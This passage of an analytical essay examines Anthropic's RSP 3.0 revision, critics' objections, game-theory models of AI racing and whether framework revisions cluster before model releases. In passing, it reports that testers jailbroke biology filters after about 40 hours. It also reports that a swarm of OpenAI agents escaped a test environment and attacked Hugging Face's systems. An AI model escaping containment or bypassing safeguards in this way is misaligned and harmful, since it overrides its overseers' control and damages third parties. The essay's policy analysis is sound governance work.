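Under the old RSP, if an Anthropic employee judged from ambiguous test results that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, the company could have to stop development for years while it tried to build something it didn't know how to build. Karnofsky thought such a pause would have little visible benefit for the public. He reports feeling enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he would not have wanted to write Risk Reports under the old rules, when "we'd constantly be needing to argue" for one of those two conclusions.

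A rule against releasing a model without its safeguards can encourage developers to declare early that the safeguards are ready. The heavier the penalty for admitting that a model has crossed a threshold, the more it matters how people interpret an unclear result.

Karnofsky also thinks people get less done when a goal is impossible than when it is difficult. His example of a good goal is resistance to jailbreaks, which ASL-3 required. Besides building classifiers, Anthropic needed other teams to fit them into its products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and persuade partners who sold the models on other platforms to use them too. Many of these people had other priorities, but they cooperated because the RSP made the goal public and official and a senior employee was responsible for it. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached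 the same level of protection without something like the RSP.

The next set of safeguards had no such effect. Staff could pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope the threshold was still far away. Even the security part of ASL-3 had mixed results, partly because people disagreed about whether it had to stop a sophisticated insider. It led to a lot of work on limiting how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, which makes it harder to steal a large file of weights. Karnofsky thinks this work was a reasonable bet, but he worries that it took effort away from duller measures that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack.

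The jailbreak goal produced a real but limited safeguard. Habryka estimated in the comments that anyone could get past the defences of any model with about ten hours of effort, which would hardly delay someone building a biological weapon. An Anthropic employee replied that Habryka's example involved a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 protections did not cover at the time. The testers behind that example added that they had later got past the biology filters too, after about 40 hours of work, and that reporting the weakness had led to a patch. Karnofsky concedes that the researchers might have spent their time better.

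A larger problem with using this example to defend version 3.0 is that Anthropic met the jailbreak goal under the old rules, when it could not release a sufficiently dangerous model without meeting it. The example is good evidence that achievable goals work, but it can't show that they work without a penalty. Karnofsky answers that the threat of a pause did little to motivate people. He thinks they acted because they knew that the leadership had publicly backed the goal and would be annoyed and embarrassed if the company missed it.

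By April 2026, Anthropic had already met two of the Roadmap's goals, but these were to launch some research projects and to write an internal report, neither of which is very hard. Finishing the jailbreak-finding method in October, nearly three months early, is better evidence.

### The grey zone

The first frameworks optimistically assumed that when a model reached a threshold, its developer would recognize that it had become dangerous, stop, and show the evidence to governments and rivals, who would then act too. That could happen only if the danger became clear to the developer and to everyone else at about the same time.

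Karnofsky argues that a wide gap separates those two moments, and he calls it the grey zone. A model enters it when the developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low, and leaves it when someone can make a convincing case that the risk is high.

Biology is the clearest example. In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out that its newest model would help someone make a weapon. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky still knew of no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The models passed most of the quick tests, so those tests could not settle whether it was. Laboratory trials are more informative, but Anthropic found that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

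For this threshold, the grey zone had already lasted longer than the roughly seven months Anthropic spent building the ASL-3 misuse protections. Under the old rules, a developer whose safeguards were not ready had to stop on entering the zone, and might wait there a long time without being able to convince anyone else. Karnofsky expected that in the political climate of 2026 a lone pause would make Anthropic "look deluded and over-alarmist" and encourage its competitors.

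A commenter called aysja drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If nobody can measure the risk well enough to agree on it, then no company knows whether its next model is safe, and this seems a strange time to remove the red lines. This is a good objection, because the grey zone explains why a pause might fail to persuade other people but doesn't show that the model is safe. Anthropic did act when it entered the zone in May 2025, but it only had to switch on a safeguard that it had nearly finished and could afford. At the next threshold, the uncertainty would be much the same but caution would cost far more.

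### Why Anthropic did not wait

Some readers suggested that Anthropic could have kept the old promise until it had to break it, since the harder safeguards might have worked out after all. Karnofsky replied that the old rules were distorting the company's work every day, and that he wanted Risk Reports to start maturing early enough for other developers to adopt them. He also thought that dropping the promise just before it became hard to keep would send rivals a much worse signal than a revision made on principle, and that this moment might come soon.

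The old RSP had an escape clause for cases where a competitor went ahead without similar protections. Anthropic could have drafted the new policy and held it back until the company invoked that clause. Karnofsky doesn't think this would clearly have been wrong, but staff would have had two incompatible plans, and he doubts that invoking the clause would have alarmed anyone.

The dates fit his account fairly well. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, recalled that many staff could see early discussion of something similar in January 2025. A company rushing to drop a rule before a launch doesn't usually spend a year on it. But a year is also long enough for a company to foresee that a deadline will be expensive to meet.

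Karnofsky and Anthropic also give different reasons for the revisions. He puts learning from design flaws first, whereas Anthropic attributes the central change to a "collective action problem", meaning that one careful developer can't make the world safe if the others race ahead. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky believes both accounts are honest, but they overlap more than his emphasis suggests, because he allows that a long slowdown might be a good idea if everyone else slowed down too. Part of what he calls bad design is therefore a rule that would make sense in a less competitive industry.

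### The people who relied on the promise

Much of the criticism had little to do with whether the old rules were good. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make its next ones harder to trust. Habryka recalled employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. In 2023, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy.

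Anthropic's defenders point out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Hubinger says he was only describing what the text required at the time. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to pass on private messages, changes its privacy policy a week later, and then passes them on. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave, but has seen few specific accounts of who promised what and who made important decisions because of it. Thomas went further in exchanges that Mowshowitz reprinted, writing that the way he and his colleagues had talked about the RSP "reflected pretty poor judgement" and that it had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety.

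None of this shows that Anthropic should have kept the rule. Habryka thinks the company was right to abandon it but should still answer for having promised it. Breaking that promise made Anthropic's later ones less credible, including those in version 3.0, and Mowshowitz now reads them as statements of intent. He has said he will admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at serious cost to itself. In November 2026 the company announced a delay of at least six weeks, which is a step in that direction but probably less than he had in mind.

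### Does flexibility let a developer do nothing?

Karnofsky acknowledges that Anthropic has to publish Risk Reports and a Roadmap but that no rule forces it to make them good, and that a less careful company could copy the policy and comply only superficially. He relies instead on outsiders, who can compare a thorough report from Anthropic with a thin one from a rival and put pressure on the rival. He also doubts that any leading developer would have paused for long because of a document like the old RSP. If he is right, the revision gave up less than it seemed to.

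This may work for documents that outsiders can read side by side, but it works less well for danger that builds up slowly. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, liked the new reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which risk rises without any single moment that causes alarm. A threshold with a penalty at least forces a decision on a particular day.

The sharpest objection concerns the pressure that Karnofsky described. If staff felt pushed to find models safe, aysja argued, then Anthropic's ability to govern itself is in doubt, and its solution was to remove the consequences of finding otherwise. Karnofsky replied that feeling pressure is not a failure of governance. He said he was describing psychology, not orders from executives, and compared it to the pressure people feel not to admit mistakes.

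The reply is true, but it does little to counter the drift view, because drift doesn't require orders either. The engineers Vaughan studied at NASA mostly believed their own risk assessments. Karnofsky has described the same process from inside a company that had not yet had an accident, whereas Vaughan had to reconstruct it from archives.

His remedy also has some support in the drift literature. Rasmussen warned that excessive margins tend to decay unpredictably under pressure, and a promise to build something impossible is an extreme example of such a margin. But version 3.0 removes only one source of pressure, the penalty that Anthropic had imposed on itself. Delaying a release would still cost the company money. It may now be easier for an assessor to write that a model is dangerous, and for the company to release it anyway.

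### GovAI's mixed verdict

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund (2026) initially opposed the revision but became more favourable as they studied it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI giving their own views, they still conclude that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have signalled that the company took the danger seriously, and a report that calls the risk too high but defends the release will not get the same reaction. They worry less about this than some critics do, partly because they already thought a pause was unlikely and the old RSP's escape clause had always made the commitment conditional.

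They also say the starting point has changed. Under the old RSP, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could lead to the same safeguards, but if nobody knows what rivals are doing, Anthropic is likely to keep the ones it began with.

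Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something else. They prefer the last, because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment on paper that the company won't honour. They value the Risk Reports especially for covering internal models, which no other leading developer does in a structured way. However, Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly assesses its own progress. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals, or board approval before releasing very capable models. Neither would have required impossible technology, so the repair argument doesn't explain their absence. They also fear that other companies will cite the revision as an excuse to weaken their frameworks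 without adding any transparency.

### How to tell repair from erosion

In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to avoid making its Roadmap goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Dropping state-proof security would do badly by that standard, since a large part of the reason was that Anthropic could not build it in time. The change counts as a repair only if it can be justified by Karnofsky's other claims, that the old rule was distorting judgements and that pausing alone would have achieved little.

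If the claim about distortion is right, and fear of the penalty was pushing staff towards comfortable answers, Anthropic should report more uncomfortable ones now that the penalty is gone. Its Risk Reports should sometimes conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, or that its safeguards fall short of the industry-wide recommendations, while the model is still earning money. If they almost never do, either the models are safer than Karnofsky feared or the pressure came mostly from somewhere else. He also said that the old rules had drawn effort away from ordinary security, so security should improve too.

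What happens to the measures that replaced the pause also matters. Anthropic strengthened them in April 2026, when version 3.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave its trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The July revision, version 3.4, was more mixed. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance were to see the unredacted Risk Reports, so that they could object if the public version left out too much. Under version 3.4, the company has to show the full text to only 200 employees, and the rest get a lightly redacted one. Anthropic plausibly explains that some of the material is very sensitive and the company is growing. It also promised in this revision to disclose when it had redacted the public version. Still, the revision narrowed one of the checks on redaction less than five months after Anthropic introduced that check.

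One such change proves little. Karnofsky has said that a future version may tighten the commitments again if the old problems mostly go away. Early guesses about an unfamiliar technology should sometimes be too strict and sometimes too lax, so bad design will become a less convincing explanation for the revisions if they keep making the rules easier to satisfy.

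## The view that no developer can keep a margin its rivals do not keep

A developer with careful staff and well-designed rules can still lose its margin, because waiting puts it at a disadvantage when rivals don't wait. RSP 3.0 dropped Anthropic's promise to pause, and Anthropic gave this as its main reason. In its strongest form, the argument is that a developer has no real choice, because if it holds a model back for a few extra weeks, it loses customers and influence to someone less careful, and the models that people end up using are no safer. Game theorists have studied this problem since long before any developer had a safety framework, and their work shows what has to be true for the argument to hold.

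### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A high µ means capability matters much more than skipping precautions in deciding who wins.

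A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows anyone's capability, even their own, so all the teams choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing to a rival: s for its own success, minus s(1 − e) for the rival's. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The team stops trimming when the gain equals the loss:

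se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

In the model, each team chooses a safety level s = µ/(ne), where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and µ is how much capability matters relative to risk-taking in deciding who wins. If µ/(ne) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety (s = 1). With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and µ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five, s falls to 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

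Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by what happened when all the teams could see one another's capabilities. The most capable team always wins, but it has to limit its safety level, s, to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Doing so would be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, whereas staying behind is worth s(1 − e), where e is the share of the value a team loses when a rival wins. The runner-up stays behind as long as se is no more than Δ, so the leader's safety level can be at most Δ/e, a limit that falls as its lead shrinks.

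With e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually means more danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that a weak one wins.

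The model describes safeguard margins poorly in one respect. Its teams compete for a single prize and choose only once, so they cannot respond to their rivals' choices. AI developers decide how long to wait before each release, and a lead may last only weeks.

### Eight weeks or two

In a smaller example, closer to the decision developers face, two equally good developers, A and B, each choose to keep either 8 or 2 weeks of margin before a release. The market is worth 100 points (all figures are invented). If both keep the same margin, each gets 50. If only one cuts to 2 weeks, it can release six weeks earlier and take 70, leaving 30 for the other. Each developer that cuts also adds 10 points to both developers' expected losses, because a serious accident would hurt the whole industry.

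| | B keeps 8 weeks | B keeps 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps 8 weeks** | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 60 |
| **A keeps 2 weeks** | A 60, B 20 | A 30, B 30 |

If B keeps its 8 weeks, A gets 60 by cutting its own and 50 by keeping them. If B cuts, A gets 30 by cutting and 20 by keeping. A does better by cutting in either case, and so does B, so both cut and get 30 each instead of the 50 each they would get if both kept the 8 weeks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied that label to the real companies.

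A gains 20 points from the head start and loses 10 from the extra danger. An eight-week margin becomes stable if A's own loss from a short margin rises above 20, for instance because a regulator adds a fine worth more than 10 points. It also becomes stable if the head start is worth less than 10, perhaps because few customers would switch over a six-week head start. Making accidents worse for B alone would not change A's choice, since A doesn't count B's losses.

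Suppose instead that customers impose a reputational penalty of 15 points on a developer that cuts its margin alone, but no penalty if both cut. Cutting to 2 weeks while the rival keeps 8 now gives A 45 points instead of 60, so neither developer wants to cut when both are at 8 weeks. But when both are at 2 weeks, neither wants to lengthen its margin alone, because it would get 20 points instead of 30. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which both developers would keep the longer margin if they trusted each other to do the same.

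Anthropic's stated policy fits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma. Under RSP 3.0, it will adopt stronger safeguards if its rivals do. As Williams and Freund note, it also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's more effective safeguards, provided the cost is comparable. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that cared only about its own payoff would have no reason to do either. The matching promise is weak evidence for this, though, because it doesn't cover safeguards that would cost Anthropic a lot more than they cost the rival.

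### What happens when rivals can respond

Even a prisoner's dilemma can support the longer margin if the players meet repeatedly. Suppose A and B each keep 8 weeks until the other cuts, and then keep 2 weeks at every later release. A developer that cuts gets 60 once and 30 from then on, instead of 50 every time. If each release counts for a fraction δ of the one before it, patience pays when

50/(1 − δ) ≥ 60 + 30δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/3.

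If the rival doesn't notice until after a second release, the cheat collects 60 twice, and δ has to be at least 0.58. Secrecy therefore makes the long margin harder to sustain, and so does a belief that one particular model will decide the race, because later releases then hardly matter.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion with a much richer model. Two firms that care only about profit choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

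A race is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In pacing, the leader stops some distance above the safety level and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may race or pace, depending on what they expect of each other.

In the simplest version, the risk is constant and both firms either pace permanently or race permanently. Suppose profits grow at 40% a year when both firms race, and safety research moves at half their top speed. Pacing then lowers growth by 20 percentage points, so both firms do better by pacing only if racing carries a disaster rate above 20% a year. A firm that also cared about harm to other people would slow down at a lower rate, but a developer that believed the rate was 2% would have no commercial reason to slow down. This makes the grey zone described earlier a problem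 for coordination too, because rivals who can't agree on how dangerous their models are may not agree that slowing down is in their interest.

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they can see their rivals, while Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder. These findings differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's newer model can respond to what they see. A firm that can conceal its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to abandon restraint. The newer model is closer to the position of AI developers, who release models often and use new ones internally before the public sees them.

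*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) supports the older result that more competitors make things worse. In its main example, three developers race through a dangerous period of AI progress in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%. Requiring every developer to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, five times the baseline, would lower it only to 54%.

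If one developer alone adopts the slower pace, the others slow down too, but not by as much. This is slightly better than the competitive argument suggests, although Gan adds that rivals' response depends on how the prize is divided and that they may not slow down under other assumptions.

The exact figures deserve little weight. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the competition so that the developers would race at the assumed speed. The finding that competition causes most of the danger therefore follows partly from these assumptions. When Gan lowered the catastrophe risk at full speed to 25%, removing the competition closed 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, down from more than 90%.

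An experiment in which people played a simplified AI race also provides some evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether players' choices between safe and unsafe development depended mainly on the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. It found that position mattered, with falling behind leading to less safe choices. Players in an experiment are not companies, but the result fits the 2013 model, in which a team's safety depends on how far ahead it is. If developers behave this way, a company should cut its margin most when a rival has just caught up or overtaken it, and keep more when it has a clear lead. Under the drift view, the margin would decline more steadily.

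### What the competitor clauses permit

Anthropic and OpenAI have both included a clause about careless rivals in their frameworks. Williams and Freund quote the two versions of Anthropic's clause that preceded RSP 3.0. OpenAI added its clause to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose conduct counts** | For example, "a clearly bad actor" | Another actor | "another frontier AI model developer" |
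| **What that actor is doing** | Scaling so recklessly that "imminent global catastrophe" is likely | Passing a threshold, or "on track to imminently pass" it, without "equivalent" mitigations | Has developed or released a High or Critical system without "comparable" safeguards |
| **What the company must do** | Loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency" | Invest significantly in making the case for US regulation | Confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |

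The 2023 clause covered something like a war. Its example applied only where AI would help defend against the reckless actor, so losing customers to a competitor would not have qualified. The 2024 wording let the developer invoke the clause in response to an ordinary competitor, even if that competitor had no bad intentions and no catastrophe was imminent.

It also let Anthropic act on a forecast, because a rival only had to be "on track". In the 8-week example, two developers with this wording could each cut to 2 weeks because each expected the other to do so, and both forecasts would then come true. OpenAI's clause guards against this by requiring rigorous confirmation that the rival has already gone ahead. The clause is broader in another way, since it covers a rival that merely develops a dangerous system. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the accompanying announcement, mentions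 only a rival that releases one.

Such clauses can work as a threat, although some critics see them as a licence to race. If A knows that B will follow it down to 2 weeks, A can expect 30 from cutting its margin instead of 60, so it should wait and get 50. This works only if A believes that B would use the clause and B can see how much margin A is keeping. The threat does not deter a rival that intends to race anyway.

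The best part of OpenAI's version is the requirement to stay more protective than the rival. If the rival keeps a 2-week margin, OpenAI can cut its own to 3 weeks but not to 2. Two developers with this rule could not keep cutting their margins in response to each other, because the rule would not allow the less careful one to make a cut. A third developer without the rule could still lead both to cut their margins to just above its own.

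OpenAI put the clause under the heading "Marginal risk", meaning the risk one developer adds to what already exists. The reasoning is sound for a single release, but the risks add up when several developers follow it. Suppose rivals' unprotected models create a 10% yearly chance of a serious attack, and one more model would add a percentage point. Holding that model back would achieve little. But if five developers each release a model for this reason, the chance rises to 15%, and each can truthfully say it added little. OpenAI promises not to "meaningfully" increase the overall risk but does not say how much is meaningful.

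Rivals' conduct can also affect a decision without anyone using the clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. This is part of an ordinary review, and the clause's conditions, such as a public announcement, don't apply.

Williams and Freund thought it better for Anthropic to rewrite its RSP than to trigger a clause in it, partly because triggering the clause would have given the company an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes releases by OpenAI, Google and xAI that were disputed because the companies were accused of breaking their own rules. OpenAI called its wording ambiguous, Google relied on tests of an earlier model, and xAI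 argued that its threshold didn't apply to a coding model. None of these defences relied on a competitor's conduct. A company that uses a clause like OpenAI's has to admit publicly that it is lowering its standards, but it can read an ordinary rule generously without admitting this. Competitive pressure could therefore be strong even if developers hardly ever use the clauses written for it.

### Investors, recruits and the value of waiting

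Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that safety policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". As Gallagher summarises their reasoning, training a leading model costs billions, and the investors and computing suppliers who pay for it won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. On this view, even a company founded for the sake of safety has to maximise profit if it wants to stay at the front.

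Hermle and Leicht argue that a developer's preferences change as it raises money, which the race models leave out because they treat a developer as one decision-maker with fixed preferences. This pressure differs slightly from competition, because investors in a company with no rivals would still want their returns early. Their prediction about the policies looks good after RSP 3.0. Their claim that investors will not tolerate costly commitments looks too strong, because Anthropic's shares rose in November 2026 when it announced a delay of at least six weeks, though a delay of a year would be a better test.

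Amodei's answer to the race to the bottom is that being careful can benefit a developer. In his November essay, he explains how he tries to make this happen in recruitment. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

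In the 8-week example, this means adding points for keeping the longer margin. If keeping 8 weeks brings in recruits and customers worth more than 10 points, both developers will keep the 8-week margin without any agreement. The evidence for an effect that large is mostly Amodei's own experience, and a practice that impresses recruits may be a much smaller sacrifice than a six-week delay.

Amodei admits that setting an example works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff. He argues that by racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, Anthropic encourages other companies to copy the racing as well as the example. He also considers the example "woefully inadequate", and points out that by Amodei's own account a company can set one from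 second place.

### Calls to slow down together

In the summer of 2026, many people at the leading developers asked for the kind of common rule that would solve the prisoner's dilemma. They were reacting to an attack on the systems of another company, Hugging Face, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had escaped from a test environment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", as Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

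The proposals became more specific in September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Pachocki also wanted the safety frameworks to become mandatory. Yet he thought the need to build defences was a strong argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly, which Kahn found circular. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

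Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and it committed to this step alone. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The order of the steps makes sense in a repeated game, because developers can't respond to a broken agreement until someone can detect the breach.

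These calls are weak evidence that any developer will wait. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would sincerely sign a petition for 8 weeks, since both prefer 50 points to 30, and then each would still cut to 2 weeks. Actual delays are better evidence, and both Anthropic and OpenAI announced some in the autumn of 2026. These delays count against the claim that a developer can never wait alone, at least for a few weeks.

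Agreeing on a common pace may also be illegal. Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. The worry behind the law is reasonable, because a common limit on pace would suit a leader better than a company trying to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, only the leader waits, while the firm behind keeps racing until it draws level.

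On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is much weaker than a speed limit. Gan notes that it has no penalties and no limit on speed, and calculates that it would not slow the race, because each developer would gain as much as before by going faster.

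This view may be a little too pessimistic. The developers in Gan's model each pick one speed and keep it, so they cannot reward a patient rival or retaliate against a hasty one. Real developers can do both, and a longer margin would be easier to sustain if audits showed them how much margin their rivals were keeping. But the audits would have to share that information with competitors, and the companies would have to care enough about later releases. Amodei did not want to rely on this, and in November he called for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules for pacing development more generally.

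## Do framework revisions fall just before releases?

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, one day before it released o3. A month later, Anthropic published RSP 2.2 eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. This timing could be coincidence, even though a developer hindered by a safety rule has the strongest motive to change it just before a launch. The leading developers now launch models so often that a revision published on any day has a fair chance of coming shortly before a launch.

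### Fourteen revisions and what followed them

The table covers fourteen revisions by five developers. It leaves out the first version of each framework because there was no earlier version to loosen. A major release is a new model at or near the top of a developer's range that it offered to outsiders, even if only to selected ones.

| Revision | Date | Next major release | Days between | Change |
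|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.0 | 15 Oct 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 Oct 2024 | 7 | Mixed |
| RSP 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 52 | Mixed |
| RSP 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 8 | Loosened |
| RSP 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 Apr 2026 | 42 | Loosened, with new reporting duties |
| RSP 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 Apr 2026 | 5 | Mostly clarified |
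| RSP 3.2 | 29 Apr 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 41 | Tightened |
| RSP 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 14 | Redefined a weapons threshold |
| RSP 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | – | – | Mixed |
| OpenAI, version 2 | 15 Apr 2025 | o3, 16 Apr 2025 | 1 | Mixed |
| Google, version 2.0 | 4 Feb 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental), 5 Feb 2025 | 1 | Mostly tightened |
| Google, version 3.0 | 22 Sept 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 | 57 | Mostly tightened |
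| Google, version 3.1 | 17 Apr 2026 | – | – | Tightened |
| Meta, new framework | Apr 2026 | – | – | Replaced the old one |
| xAI, final version | 20 Aug 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, 19 Sept 2025 | 30 | Turned a draft into a policy |

A dash marks a revision that the calculations below leave out. The gaps after RSP 3.2 and 3.3 may be shorter than the table shows, because Claude Opus 4.8 already existed when Fable 5 launched. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Fable 5 launched with safeguards that passed risky requests to Opus 4.8.

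The last column involves some judgement, because many revisions loosen one rule and tighten another. RSP 2.1, for example, tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It also dropped a commitment to design the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic had models at the current one. Anthropic called the revision's changes minor, and said this commitment would add needless complexity now that its thresholds no longer came in neat levels. That is plausible, but the commitment had also guaranteed some lead time for the tests.

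### How often chance would produce these gaps

Suppose a developer makes N major releases a year, at random times. In any stretch of w days it will make Nw/365 releases on average, and the chance that it makes none is exp(−Nw/365). So the chance that a revision on a random date comes within w days before a release is

1 − exp(−Nw/365).

If a developer averages eight releases a year, at random times, and chooses its framework revision dates without regard to them, about 26% of revisions (1 − exp(−0.307)) would still fall in the 14 days before a release.

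Actual release rates differ a lot. Anthropic made three major releases in 2024, five in 2025, and six in the first 160 days of 2026, so its rate rose from an average of four a year in 2024 and 2025 to about 14 a year in 2026. In 2025, OpenAI made about eight, Google five and xAI four.

| Developer | Releases a year | Chance for one revision | Revisions within 14 days before a release | Chance of at least that many |
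|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 in 2024–25, 14 in 2026 | 14%, then 42% | 4 of 7 | 11% |
| OpenAI | 8 | 26% | 1 of 1 | 26% |
| Google | 5 | 17% | 1 of 2 | 32% |
| xAI | 4 | 14% | 0 of 1 | 100% |

None of these results is remarkable alone. Anthropic's is the most suggestive, but by 2026 the company was releasing models so often that even a random date had a 42% chance of counting as just before a release. RSP 3.1 came out five days before Mythos Preview, but that is much weaker evidence than the same gap would have been in 2024.

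Of the four developers' eleven revisions, six came in the two weeks before a release. If the timing were random, we would expect about three in that period, and six or more only about 3% of the time. We would also expect about three in the two weeks after a release, and that is how many there were: RSP 3.0 (after Claude Sonnet 4.6), RSP 3.2 (after Claude Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's version 2 (after GPT-4.1). So revisions do seem to cluster somewhat before releases in particular.

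However, the 3% figure would rise to roughly 10% if the three revisions with dashes all turned out to be far from a release. The calculation also treats the revisions as independent, which they aren't. Anthropic published RSP 3.1 partly because readers of version 3.0 had found two passages unclear, so one rewrite produced two rows in the table.

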